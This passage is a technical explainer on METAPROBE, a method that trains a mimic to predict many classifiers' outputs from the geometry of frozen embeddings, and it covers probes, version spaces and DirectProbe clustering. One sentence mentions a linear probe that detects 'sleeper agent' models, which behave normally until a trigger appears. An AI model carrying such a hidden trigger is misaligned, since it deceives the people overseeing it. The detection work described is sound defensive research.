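# Predicting a trained classifier's outputs from the geometry of its input embeddings

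## Embeddings, probes and the change of target

Probing is a family of methods for studying the vectors that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Usually, a researcher trains a small classifier on those vectors to reproduce labels that people assigned, and takes the classifier's accuracy as a sign of what the vectors contain. *METAPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2023) instead trains a model to reproduce the predictions of other classifiers, including their mistakes. The model receives only geometric information, such as how far a vector lies from groups of labelled examples and how much the layout of those groups would change if the vector joined one of them. If the model predicts well, the layout must hold much of the information needed to predict a classifier's output. It is harder to establish whether the layout also causes that output.

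### From a preposition to a label

A language model converts each word of a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to guess masked words, produces 768 numbers per word in its smaller "base" version. These numbers can serve as coordinates, which makes each embedding a point in a 768-dimensional space, where points can be near or far from each other and form separate groups. Researchers call the mapping from inputs to points a representation. RoBERTa computes each embedding from the full sentence, so the same word has a different embedding in each sentence.

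The preposition "in" can mark a time or a place, so a classifier that receives only RoBERTa's embedding of "in" can tell the two senses apart only if that embedding contains information about the surrounding sentence. *Comprehensive Supersense Disambiguation of English Prepositions and Possessives* (Schneider, Hwang and colleagues, 2018) labels the prepositions in a corpus of online consumer reviews by sense, using an inventory of 50 labels. In one reviewer's sentence, "I was booked for 2 nights at this hotel in Oct 2007", "in" has the label TIME. In the paper's own example, "Vernon lives in England", it has the label LOCUS, meaning a location. Some prepositions are less ambiguous. The annotation guidelines, *Adposition and Case Supersenses v2* (Schneider, Han and colleagues, 2017), note that "during" is unambiguously temporal, while "in", "at" and "on" can also mark a place.

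The label that human annotators gave an example is its gold label. Gold labels are less certain than the name implies. For the 2018 paper, five of its authors labelled the same 216 items from *The Little Prince*, once for the role the preposition marks in the scene and once for its function, the meaning the preposition itself contributes. In "Vernon works at Grunnings", the role is that of an employer, but "at" contributes a location. Pairs of annotators agreed on 74.4% of the roles and 81.3% of the functions. The running example uses the role labels.

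To fit a classifier on frozen embeddings, a researcher runs RoBERTa over the sentences, stores the embedding of each preposition and leaves RoBERTa unchanged from then on. Zhou and Srikumar had 4,282 prepositions for training and 457 for testing, with 47 role labels. The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies the embedding $e$ by a table of weights $W$ and adds a list of constants $b$, which gives one score per label. The softmax function then turns the 47 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

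$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(We + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to give the gold labels of the training examples high probability, by minimising the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the gold label $y$. A linear classifier divides the embedding space with flat surfaces and assigns one label to each region. Replacing $We + b$ with a small neural network allows the surfaces to curve.

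### What a probe's accuracy measures

The same classifier is called a probe when researchers use it to learn about the embeddings rather than to label prepositions. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used the word for linear classifiers that they fitted at every layer of an image-recognition network. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar probe, a binary linear classifier fitted on the vectors that current language models compute at the last token of a sentence, usually the punctuation mark.

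On the preposition roles, a linear probe on RoBERTa-base embeddings reached an accuracy of 79.65%, predicting the gold label for 364 of the 457 test prepositions. This accuracy reflects how easily a linear classifier can use the information in the embeddings, not how much information they contain. Alain and Bengio explain that no layer of a network can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. Yet on ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. Part of the early error may also come from their pooling of each layer's features across the picture, which kept the probes small but discarded detail.

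A probe's accuracy also depends partly on the probe itself. With 47 labels and 768 coordinates, the probe has 36,143 parameters but only 4,282 training examples, so it may memorise them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the standard check, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised in 2019. They fitted the same probe to randomised labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracted its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021), an earlier study of embedding geometry, also found that the same classifier's accuracy on preposition senses varied by up to about 8% between training runs.

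Belinkov's main objection concerns the model that produced the embeddings. A probe may find the difference between TIME and LOCUS in RoBERTa's vectors although RoBERTa makes no use of it when it guesses masked words. Accuracy shows a correlation between embedding and label, and a causal claim needs an intervention. One such intervention is amnesic probing, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of interpretability research. For a property with two values, the researcher takes the direction $w$ along which the probe separates them and removes it from the vector $h$:

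$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

If the model then does markedly worse at its own task, the removed information contributed to its behaviour. Unchanged performance is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

In the same survey, Barez and colleagues accept probes for showing that a property is present, comparing layers, auditing models and suggesting hypotheses to test by other means. They reject a probe's accuracy as evidence that the model uses the property, and low accuracy as proof that the property is absent. For some tasks, showing that a property is present is enough. The survey describes a linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in their input. The detector's AUROC exceeded 99%, so a randomly chosen input with the trigger nearly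 always scored higher than one without it.

Zhou and Srikumar raise a different complaint from Belinkov's, though the two are easy to confuse. Theirs concerns the classifier that a researcher fits on top of the embeddings, not what RoBERTa does with its own vectors. Two classifiers could each label 364 test prepositions correctly in different ways. One might in effect copy the label of the nearest group of training examples, while the other depends on where a boundary between two distant groups happens to run. The accuracy of 79.65% shows that a classifier can recover the role from the embedding, but not how it does so. Amnesic probing doesn't show this either, because it tests RoBERTa rather than the classifier.

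### Three targets for one preposition

*METAPROBE* proposes predicting the outputs of trained classifiers instead of gold labels. A task-classifier is a classifier trained in the ordinary way on embeddings and gold labels. A mimic is a model trained to predict the outputs of task-classifiers.

A hard case from the annotation guidelines, "I haven't seen them in that setting", shows the difference. The preposition "in" suggests a place, but the guidelines label its role CIRCUMSTANCE, which is for background conditions, and use LOCUS only for its function. Suppose this sentence is among the test examples and a task-classifier predicts LOCUS for the role. That would be an ordinary error. Schneider and colleagues found that their automatic labelling systems predicted LOCUS too often, which they attributed to its being the most frequent label.

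An ordinary probe's target is the gold label, CIRCUMSTANCE. For a mimic of that single task-classifier, the target is the classifier's prediction, LOCUS, so answering CIRCUMSTANCE is an error even though it matches the gold label. A mimic of many task-classifiers should predict the proportion of classifiers that choose each label. If 600 out of 1,000 classifiers predict LOCUS and 400 predict CIRCUMSTANCE, the target is 60% LOCUS and 40% CIRCUMSTANCE, which is the predicted label distribution for this example.

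Zhou and Srikumar chose the proportions, and the variation between training runs is one good reason. A mimic of one classifier would learn the effects of that classifier's random starting point along with whatever the embeddings impose on every classifier. A more general reason is the Rashomon effect, which Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. The statistician Leo Breiman gave this name to the common situation in which several models predict about equally well while relying on different features. With many classifiers in the target, the mimic has to capture the spread of their answers. The drawback is that the target now describes a population. A mimic may correctly forecast a 60–40 split without showing which classifiers will fall on which side, or whether those that agree do so for the same reasons.

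Only the mimic's target changes. Every task-classifier is still trained on gold labels, which also label the clusters against which the mimic's geometric inputs are measured. If the annotators labelled a kind of preposition inconsistently, the inconsistency can therefore affect the mimic through both the task-classifier and the clusters.

### Earlier imitators

Training one model on another's answers is a much older idea than RoBERTa. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm for producing a version of a neural network that people can read. TREPAN grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the input's features, using the network's outputs as labels. Few training examples reach the branches far down a tree, so TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to a branch and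 has the network classify them. It therefore chooses each test using at least 1,000 examples.

On four datasets, the trees gave the same answer as their networks for between 85.7% and 95.9% of the test examples. Craven and Shavlik called this percentage fidelity, to distinguish it from accuracy against the gold labels. On heart-disease records, TREPAN's trees were 81.8% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the networks and 71.0% for trees that the standard C4.5 algorithm grew from the gold labels. The change of target may not explain all of the improvement over C4.5, since TREPAN also used a richer kind of test. But another algorithm that used the same kind of test as TREPAN and learned from the gold labels reached only 74.6%.

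Later methods imitated trained models for other purposes. Distillation, which spread in the mid-2010s, trains a small network on the output probabilities of a large one, mainly to reduce computation. DistilBERT, one of the four representations in Zhou and Srikumar's experiments, is a distilled version of the language model BERT. LIME, from 2016, explains a single prediction by altering the input in many small ways, recording the model's outputs, and fitting a simple model that needs to be accurate only near that input. Vidal and Ferry count such surrogate models among the standard forms of after-the-fact explanation and warn that such explanations can be misleading or unstable.

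All these imitators receive the original model's inputs or a simplified version of them. This works for TREPAN because each of the 13 features in a heart patient's record has a meaning, so a doctor can understand a test on it. The 768 coordinates of an embedding have no such meanings. A linear imitator that received the coordinates could also match a linear task-classifier perfectly by learning the same $W$ and $b$, and nobody would learn anything from the match.

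The mimic in *METAPROBE* receives no coordinates, words or label names. For the "in" of "in Oct 2007", its inputs would include the distance from the embedding to the centre of a nearby cluster, but nothing to show that the cluster is labelled TIME. This makes imitation harder, so success is more informative. It also makes the mimic portable, because distances between points and clusters can be measured in any labelled embedding space, however many dimensions or labels it has.

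Belinkov's distinction between finding information and showing that it is used also applies to the classifier. A linear task-classifier multiplies and adds, but never computes a distance to a cluster. A mimic that predicts its answers from such distances captures a regularity in those answers, which the classifier may produce by quite different arithmetic. How well this supports Zhou and Srikumar's "geometric explanation" depends on how closely the mimic agrees with the classifiers and whether simpler rules would agree just as well.

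For one dataset and one representation, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the embeddings of the labelled training examples and keep them frozen.
2. Divide those embeddings into clusters, each with a single gold label, so that no cluster overlaps a cluster of another label.
3. Train many task-classifiers on the same embeddings and gold labels.
4. Create new points between pairs of training embeddings, and record what share of the task-classifiers predicts each label for each point.
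5. Describe each new point by its geometric relations to the clusters near it.
6. Fit the mimic to predict the recorded shares from those descriptions.
7. Apply the mimic to test examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

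## Choosing the classifiers to imitate and the points they label

A mimic learns from pairs, each made up of a point in the embedding space and the predicted label distribution at that point. Building a mimic therefore involves deciding which task-classifiers to train and where in the space to record their predictions. For every combination of dataset and representation, Zhou and Srikumar trained 1,010 classifiers, about four fifths of them neural networks with two hidden layers, and recorded their predictions at artificial points between training embeddings. Success at imitating these classifiers at these points does not by itself show that a mimic can imitate classifiers in general or predict their outputs on real sentences.

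### Counting predictions

Let $H$ be the set of task-classifiers and $h(x)$ the label that the classifier $h$ predicts for the embedding $x$. The predicted label distribution is

$$P_{\mathrm{pred}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \mathbf{1}[h(x) = y]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]$ equals 1 if $h$ predicts the label $y$ for $x$ and 0 otherwise. In Zhou and Srikumar's example, 90 of 100 classifiers predict label A, 5 predict B and 5 predict C, so the distribution is 90% A, 5% B and 5% C. Computing this distribution doesn't require the gold label.

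Besides the majority's answer, these percentages show that B and C are possible confusions and that a classifier drawn at random has a 10% chance of departing from the majority. We can also calculate from them that 925 of the 4,950 possible pairs of classifiers, or 18.7%, give different labels. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) includes this average over pairs, called pairwise disagreement, among its measures of how much well-performing models conflict on a single input.

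Each classifier also has a label distribution of its own, the probabilities that come out of its softmax. The two kinds of distribution look alike and are easy to confuse. Suppose 100 classifiers choose between TIME and LOCUS for one preposition:

| The classifiers | Their probabilities for TIME | Predicted label distribution | Mean probability of TIME | Variance of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
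| Confident and divided | 0.99 for 50 of them, 0.01 for the other 50 | 50% TIME, 50% LOCUS | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hesitant and agreed | 0.51 for all 100 | 100% TIME | 0.51 | 0 |
| Hesitant and divided | 0.51 for 50 of them, 0.49 for the other 50 | 50% TIME, 50% LOCUS | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

Averaging the classifiers' probabilities would give almost the same target when confident classifiers disagree as when uncertain ones agree. Counting their predictions separates these cases completely, but it gives the same 50–50 target whether the evenly split classifiers are confident or uncertain. The geometry probably differs between those two cases. Uncertain classifiers have boundaries close to the point, so tiny differences between them decide the label, while confident classifiers that disagree have boundaries well away from the point, on different sides of it. The variance of the probabilities would distinguish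 the two cases, but the counts a mimic learns from don't include it.

Zhou and Srikumar take a uniform distribution over the labels as a sign that the representation is not informative about the example. That interpretation fits well when the individual classifiers are uncertain. When they are confident but evenly split, the embedding may instead contain evidence for each label, with the random initialization determining which evidence a classifier relies on.

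### The 1,010 classifiers

Zhou and Srikumar trained 101 architectures from ten random starts each. One architecture is linear. Another 20 have a single hidden layer, with one of four widths (128, 256, 512 or 1,024 units) and one of five activation functions, the non-linear functions that the units apply to their inputs. The remaining 80 have two hidden layers, each with one of the same four widths, and one of the five activation functions (4 × 4 × 5). This gives 10 linear classifiers, 200 with one hidden layer and 800 with two.

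Zhou and Srikumar treat the predicted label distribution as a property of the representation and the example, not of any specific classifier. No single classifier influences it much, but the mix of classifiers does. Networks with two hidden layers contribute 79% of every target distribution, and linear classifiers contribute 1%. If all the linear classifiers label a preposition LOCUS, the one-layer networks split evenly between LOCUS and CIRCUMSTANCE, and all the two-layer networks choose CIRCUMSTANCE, the formula gives LOCUS 10.9%. Weighting the three families equally would give it 50%. Neither figure is more correct, because they describe different populations of classifiers. Two-layer networks dominate Zhou and Srikumar's population because a second layer allows many more combinations of widths.

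The weighting would matter little if the families mostly agreed. On the preposition roles with RoBERTa-base, the 1,010 classifiers have a mean accuracy of 79.13%, close to the linear probe's 79.65%. These similar accuracies are consistent with broad agreement but don't establish it, because classifiers with the same accuracy can make different errors.

In other respects the population is narrow. Every classifier learned from the same training examples with the same loss, the same optimiser (AdamW), a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 128 and at most 50 iterations. The population includes no decision trees, nearest-neighbour rules or support vector machines. The classifiers are at best a small and rather uniform sample of the version space, the set of all classifiers that fit the training labels without error. Zhou and Srikumar's claims about how task-classifiers decide therefore rest on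 evidence from small neural networks trained with a single recipe.

Ten starts are also too few to estimate a separate label distribution for each architecture. If the true share of a label is 50%, an estimate from ten independent classifiers has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the 101 separate targets would be mostly noise. With 1,010 independent classifiers, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which makes the pooled target usable.

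The drawback is the computing time. On a single Titan graphics card, training a full set of classifiers for one dataset and representation took between half an hour and 88 hours. The fastest set was for CoNLL04, a dataset of relations between phrases, which has 1,283 training examples. The slowest was for part-of-speech tagging, with 16,860 examples and the larger RoBERTa. The preposition roles took 4.5 hours with RoBERTa-base, or about 16 seconds per classifier. Zhou and Srikumar trained 20,200 classifiers in roughly 290 hours across all 20 combinations of dataset and representation.

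A smaller set of classifiers might have been enough. With 100 classifiers, the worst-case standard error at each labeled point is 5 percentage points, and errors of that size should largely average out when a mimic with few parameters learns from thousands of labeled points.

### How much equally accurate classifiers differ

Imitating many classifiers is useful only if they differ. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how much they differ. Two classifiers can give different labels only where at least one is wrong, so a pair with the average accuracy on preposition roles could disagree on anywhere from none of the test examples to 41.7% of them, which is twice their error rate.

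*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) relies on the Generalization Disagreement Equality, according to which the rate at which two independently trained models disagree is about the same as the error rate of a single model. The equality holds if the set of models is well calibrated, meaning roughly that a label predicted by 70% of the models is right 70% of the time. For the preposition roles, it would imply disagreement on about 21% of the test examples. Zhou and Srikumar don't report a disagreement rate. The actual rate could well be lower, because classifiers that share their embeddings and training data are likely to share errors too. For example, if all 1,010 classifiers label "in that setting" LOCUS, they all make the same error and so don't disagree.

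Lockfisch and colleagues also measured disagreement directly. They took image networks with pretrained weights, replaced the last layer with a random one, and trained the whole network. They did this 50 times for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and architecture, which gave 1,000 models. Only two differed significantly in accuracy from the best model in their group at the 95% level. Yet the share of images on which a group's 50 models were not unanimous ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with one architecture, to 50%, for breast ultrasound with another. Some images got the same wrong label from every model. These images are the most useful for testing a mimic, because a model that had only learned the task well would label them correctly and so fail to match the classifier.

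Training could change the whole network, so the 50 models no longer shared their embeddings by the end. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Zhou and Srikumar's situation. Its networks were trained on three datasets of fixed numerical features and had two hidden layers of 256 units. Some of the 1,010 have the same shape, but these networks were trained with a different optimiser and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Each pool held 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in the units that dropout switched off.

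Initial weights generally mattered most. On ISOLET, a dataset of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy at a batch size of 128 was 1.8 points when the initial weights varied and 0.9 when only the data order did. Apicella and colleagues then kept only the networks within a small tolerance of the best in each pool and computed ambiguity, the share of test examples on which at least two of these networks disagree. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed more. Zhou and Srikumar gave each architecture ten initialisations, so they varied the factor that probably produces most of the disagreement.

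Ambiguity is a poor substitute for the predicted label distribution in a set this large. Adding classifiers can raise ambiguity but never lower it, and if one of the 1,010 classifiers disagrees with the rest, the example counts as ambiguous even though its label distribution changes by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

It would be rash to conclude from a unanimous distribution that all 1,010 classifiers reached the label in the same way. Apicella and colleagues compared pairs of networks that gave an input the same label, using four standard attribution methods to identify which input features contributed most to it. The features overlapped imperfectly, and on the numerical datasets the overlap was generally lowest when the initial weights had varied. They add that attribution scores do not reveal causal mechanisms.

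### Same accuracy, different boundaries

Two classifiers can label every test example alike and still place their boundaries differently between those examples. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, using frozen embeddings of images, text and both together. They fitted linear classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. From each test embedding, they searched for a nearby point with a different predicted label. Each step moved in the direction that raises the runner-up label's score, and the search was limited to a fixed radius and number of steps. The success rate is the share of test embeddings from which the search finds such a point.

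Accuracy varied across the classifiers by no more than 3 percentage points in 22 of the 23 combinations of dataset and representation, but the success rate could vary much more. For film reviews with BERT embeddings, accuracy was the same to two decimal places, while the success rate varied by 33 points. For film posters and plot summaries, embedded with an image model and RoBERTa, accuracy varied by 2 points and the success rate by 59. At the other extreme, the success rate varied by only 6 points for chest X-rays embedded with the same image model.

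These ranges do not measure how often the classifiers disagree on test examples, and the identical accuracies do not show whether they disagree at all. The ranges can also depend on the size of the weights as well as the position of the boundary. For a linear classifier, the direction that raises a label's score is that label's weight vector, so the search takes longer steps when the weights are larger. Two classifiers with the same boundary but differently scaled weights could have different success rates if the search runs out of steps. Gemou and colleagues varied the search settings and found the ranking of models broadly stable, though the step size affected it more than the choice of optimiser did.

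With a penalty on large weights, fitting a linear classifier has a single best solution, which every random start should eventually reach. The linear classifiers presumably differ because training stopped before that point. Gemou and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty, which moved the boundaries closer to or further from the data. The success rate fell as the distance grew, while accuracy barely changed. Zhou and Srikumar did not vary the penalty across their classifiers, so their set lacks this source of variation in boundary placement.

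A mimic can therefore learn things from predictions in the gaps between examples that it can't learn from predictions on test examples. This is a reason to record predictions at artificial points, whatever their drawbacks.

### Different weights, similar predictions

Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare classifiers' weights, can be a very misleading measure of how varied the classifiers are, because a weight affects the predictions only to the extent that the data vary along its direction. The similarity is 1 for two weight vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

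Take embeddings with two coordinates, where the standard deviation is 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. A classifier with weights (1, 3) and another with weights (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look nearly opposed. Yet their scores typically differ by only about 0.06, against a typical size of 1, and the two will label almost every point alike. A better comparison weights the directions by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in each direction:

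$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is simply the correlation between the two classifiers' scores on the data. In the example it is 0.998.

Real embeddings resemble the example. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to separate true from false statements using vectors from Llama-3.3-70B. These vectors have 8,192 coordinates, but the data effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions. The remaining dimensions add noise to the probes' weights and can hide a real similarity between probes. The paper tested how well a probe fitted on one dataset separated true from false statements in another, and compared its weights with those of a probe fitted on the second dataset. The covariance-weighted cosine between the weights accounted for 98% of the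 variation in performance, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the comparison across three models and 24 datasets. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%.

Weights are also an unreliable guide to where the classes lie. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the weight vectors of 150 probes changed with the questions used for training, whereas the difference between the two class means stayed stable. Multiplying the weights by the covariance gave almost exactly that difference, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the raw weights and the multiplied weights was only 0.30 for one language model and 0.23 for another. The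 paper's explanation is that a probe may weight some dimensions only to cancel noise that they share with informative ones. These results favour the kind of input that *METAPROBE* uses, because the positions of labelled groups are steadier than the weights of a classifier that separates them.

For networks with hidden layers, comparing weights is harder still: reordering the hidden units changes the list of weights and leaves every prediction as it was. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove that such networks can agree closely in their predictions however far apart their weights are. Take two models that predict a number, with mean squared errors $E_1$ and $E_2$ against the true values, and let $E_{\mathrm{avg}}$ be the error of a third model that averages their predictions. The mean squared difference $D$ between the two models' predictions is then

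$$D = 2E_1 + 2E_2 - 4E_{\mathrm{avg}}$$ If both models have an error of 0.10 and their average has 0.095, $D$ is 0.02. The models can differ a lot only if averaging them helps a lot. But two networks of size $n$, placed side by side, make one network of size $2n$ that computes their average. So if doubling the size would hardly reduce the lowest achievable error, averaging cannot help much either, and two well-trained networks of size $n$ must predict nearly the same values. The condition of near-optimal training is demanding, and even a small difference in scores can change the label of a point close to a boundary. The sensible course is to compare predictions, as Zhou and Srikumar do.

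### Points between training embeddings

The training embeddings are unsuitable points for recording predictions. The task-classifiers have already learned the gold labels there, so many would repeat those labels and agree more than they would on new examples. The clusters are also made of these embeddings, so each embedding would lie inside a cluster with the same label. A mimic could then reproduce most of the targets by giving the label of the cluster that contains the point, and would learn almost nothing about points outside the clusters.

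Zhou and Srikumar instead draw two training embeddings $v_0$ and $v_1$ at random and pick a point on the line between them:

$$v_s = \alpha v_0 + (1-\alpha)v_1$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. They repeat this 20,000 times and collect the predictions of all 1,010 classifiers at each point, some 20 million predictions in all. Such a point corresponds to no sentence. Zhou and Srikumar reply that the classifiers receive only vectors, with nothing to show whether a vector came from meaningful text, and that any points will serve if their distribution resembles that of real data. TREPAN's artificial inputs rested on a similar idea.

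Interpolation has an advantage where the two embeddings have different labels, because it supplies points in the gap between them, where real examples may seldom fall. Suppose that $v_1$ is a TIME preposition and $v_0$ a LOCUS preposition, and that the classifiers label both correctly. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, every classifier must switch from TIME to LOCUS. If each switches once and no third label intervenes, the share that predicts LOCUS at a given $\alpha$ is the share whose boundary lies before that point. The recorded distributions therefore show how the 1,010 boundaries are spread across the gap.

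The condition that the points resemble real data is hard to meet, because averaging pulls points towards the mean of the data. For two independent draws, the expected squared distance from the mean is multiplied by $\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2$. At the midpoint this factor is 1/2, so the typical distance falls to 0.71 of its original value. Averaged over all values of $\alpha$, the factor is 2/3 and the typical distance falls to about 0.82.

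The shrinkage is equal in every direction, so it leaves the correlation between two linear classifiers' scores unchanged. But it does change distances, which are the mimic's input. Stretching all the points back outwards would not correct the distances, because the average of two embeddings from one compact group is still about as far from the overall mean as the group is, and stretching would push it beyond the group.

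A sharper mismatch is that a point between two members of one cluster always lies inside that cluster's convex hull, but a real test point almost never does. The convex hull is the smallest region that contains a set of points and every straight line between them. The 4,282 training prepositions have 47 labels, so they form at least 47 clusters, with at most 91 members on average. A hull needs at least 769 points to have any volume in 768 dimensions, and at most five clusters could be that large. The other hulls are flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new embedding has practically no chance of landing exactly on one.

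Even the hull of the entire training set would contain few test points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread uniformly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of $N$ earlier ones unless $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$. By that rule, 4,282 points would be enough for about 34 dimensions, while 768 dimensions would require more than $10^{100}$ points.

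Embeddings don't fill a ball uniformly, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked real embeddings. They took 512-dimensional embeddings from an image network and kept only some of the coordinates. With 10 coordinates, 92% of the test images in CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, lay inside the hull of 50,000 training images. This fell to 21% with 20 coordinates and zero with 30.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the broader conclusion. He compressed the activity of networks' last hidden layers into the few dimensions that describe it, and in that compressed space most test examples lay inside the training hull. He also argues that being inside the hull does not seem to be what matters for a network's performance. The two results are compatible, but *METAPROBE* measures its hulls in the full embedding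 space, so Balestriero and colleagues' result is the one that applies to its inputs. Bonnasse-Gahot's result suggests that compressing the embeddings first might bring artificial and real points closer together.

Currently, all 20,000 points lie inside the hull of the training set, and every point between two members of a cluster lies inside that cluster. A linear classifier that labels both members correctly must give the same label to every point between them, and the networks will probably do so in most cases. The mimic therefore gets many easy examples of the rule that points inside a cluster take its label, but this rule hardly ever applies to real text. For the same reason, the mimic's fidelity on artificial points may poorly predict its fidelity on real ones.

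Unlabelled text would avoid much of this. The target needs no gold label, so it is enough to run RoBERTa over more online reviews, pick out the prepositions and record what the 1,010 classifiers predict. Reviews are plentiful, and their embeddings would lie at realistic distances from the clusters. Some tasks need more preparation. For example, before the relation between two phrases can be classified, the phrases must be found. Text from another source could also introduce other differences. And the classifiers may nearly all agree on most ordinary prepositions, which would leave few points in the gaps between clusters, so a mixture of real and interpolated points looks better than either alone.

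If no more text is available, a researcher could divide the labelled examples into five parts, build the clusters and classifiers from four of them, and record predictions on the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out in turn would make all 4,282 prepositions usable as points, but it would require training five sets of classifiers. Zhou and Srikumar used interpolated points throughout, including to tune the mimic's settings, so the final test was the first time the mimic was applied to real embeddings.

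## Dividing the labelled embedding space into clusters

Zhou and Srikumar use DirectProbe, the algorithm from their 2021 paper, to form the clusters against which the mimic's inputs are measured. They designed the clusters to summarise all the classifiers that fit the training data. For the preposition roles, each cluster contains all the examples of one role. Most pairs of roles would separate just as cleanly with randomly assigned labels, so the clean separation is weak evidence about RoBERTa.

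### The version space

Zhou and Srikumar take the idea of a version space from Tom Mitchell's work of 1982. They relax the requirement of a perfect fit and allow a share $\epsilon$ of training errors. For a representation $E$, a labelled dataset $D$ and a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate classifiers, they define

$$V_\epsilon(\mathcal{H},E,D)=\{h\in\mathcal{H} : \mathrm{err}(h,E,D)\le\epsilon\}$$

Zhou and Srikumar argue that a larger version space makes learning easier because it contains more good classifiers that training can reach.

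Nobody can list every classifier that fits the labelled embeddings, so DirectProbe uses a property they share. If the TIME embeddings lie in one region and the LOCUS embeddings in another, a classifier that fits both must change its prediction somewhere between them. The gaps between differently labelled groups therefore show roughly where the boundaries can run. The gaps are exact for flat boundaries, because a flat surface that separates two groups cannot cut through the convex hull of either. A sharply curved boundary can cut into a hull by passing between its examples, so the gaps are only an approximation for neural networks.

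DirectProbe groups the labelled embeddings into clusters so that it can find the gaps between them. The clusters should keep different labels apart. There should also be as few of them as possible, because otherwise each example could be its own cluster. A label may need several clusters, for example when its embeddings form a ring around those of another label.

### Merging from the bottom up

The algorithm works as follows:

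1. Make every training example a cluster of its own.
2. Among clusters with the same label, find the two whose centroids, or mean points, are closest, ignoring any flagged pair.
3. Form the union of the two.
4. Test whether the hull of the union overlaps any cluster with a different label.
5. If it does, flag the pair and leave the two clusters separate. If it doesn't, replace them with the union.
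6. Return to step 2 until no unflagged pair remains.

If three TIME examples lie at positions 1, 2 and 6 on a line and one LOCUS example lies at 4, the algorithm first merges 1 and 2. It cannot merge this cluster with 6 because the combined hull would run from 1 to 6 and contain the LOCUS example, so it flags the pair and stops with three clusters. If the points also have a second coordinate, 1 for the LOCUS example and 0 for the others, the LOCUS example no longer lies between the TIME examples, and the algorithm ends with one cluster per label. The extra dimension removes the overlap even though it may be unrelated to the labels.

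Computing a whole hull in 768 dimensions is hopeless, but the overlap test in step 4 doesn't require it. Two finite groups $C$ and $C'$ have separate hulls exactly when some vector $w$ and number $b$ satisfy

$$w^\top x+b\ge 1 \;\text{ for every } x\in C,\qquad w^\top x+b\le -1 \;\text{ for every } x\in C'$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The solver only has to determine whether a solution exists. The values 1 and −1 are chosen for convenience, because scaling up $w$ and $b$ makes any strict separation satisfy the constraints.

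In the example on the line, $w=-1$ and $b=3$ separate the TIME examples at 1 and 2 from the LOCUS example at 4. If the TIME group also contains an example at 6, no $w$ and $b$ can separate the groups. The point 4 equals 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6, so its score is the same weighted average of the scores at 1 and 6. If both scores are at least 1, the score at 4 is at least 1, so it cannot be −1 or less as the LOCUS label requires.

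Running this test after every merge would be slow, so Zhou and Srikumar's implementation first merges each label's points into a single cluster without testing, then checks the result for overlaps. If it finds one, it returns to the merge that first caused an overlap and continues from there with tests. It also reuses earlier test results, because enlarging two overlapping clusters cannot separate them, and shrinking two separate clusters cannot make them overlap.

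The algorithm is greedy, so it may return more clusters than necessary. But if the complete label groups don't overlap, every merge succeeds regardless of order, and the algorithm returns one cluster per label. These clusters are the same groups that the annotators supplied.

### The width of the gap

DirectProbe measures the gap between two clusters as the shortest distance between their hulls. This distance equals the full width of the empty band around the max-margin hyperplane that a support vector machine (SVM) finds between them.

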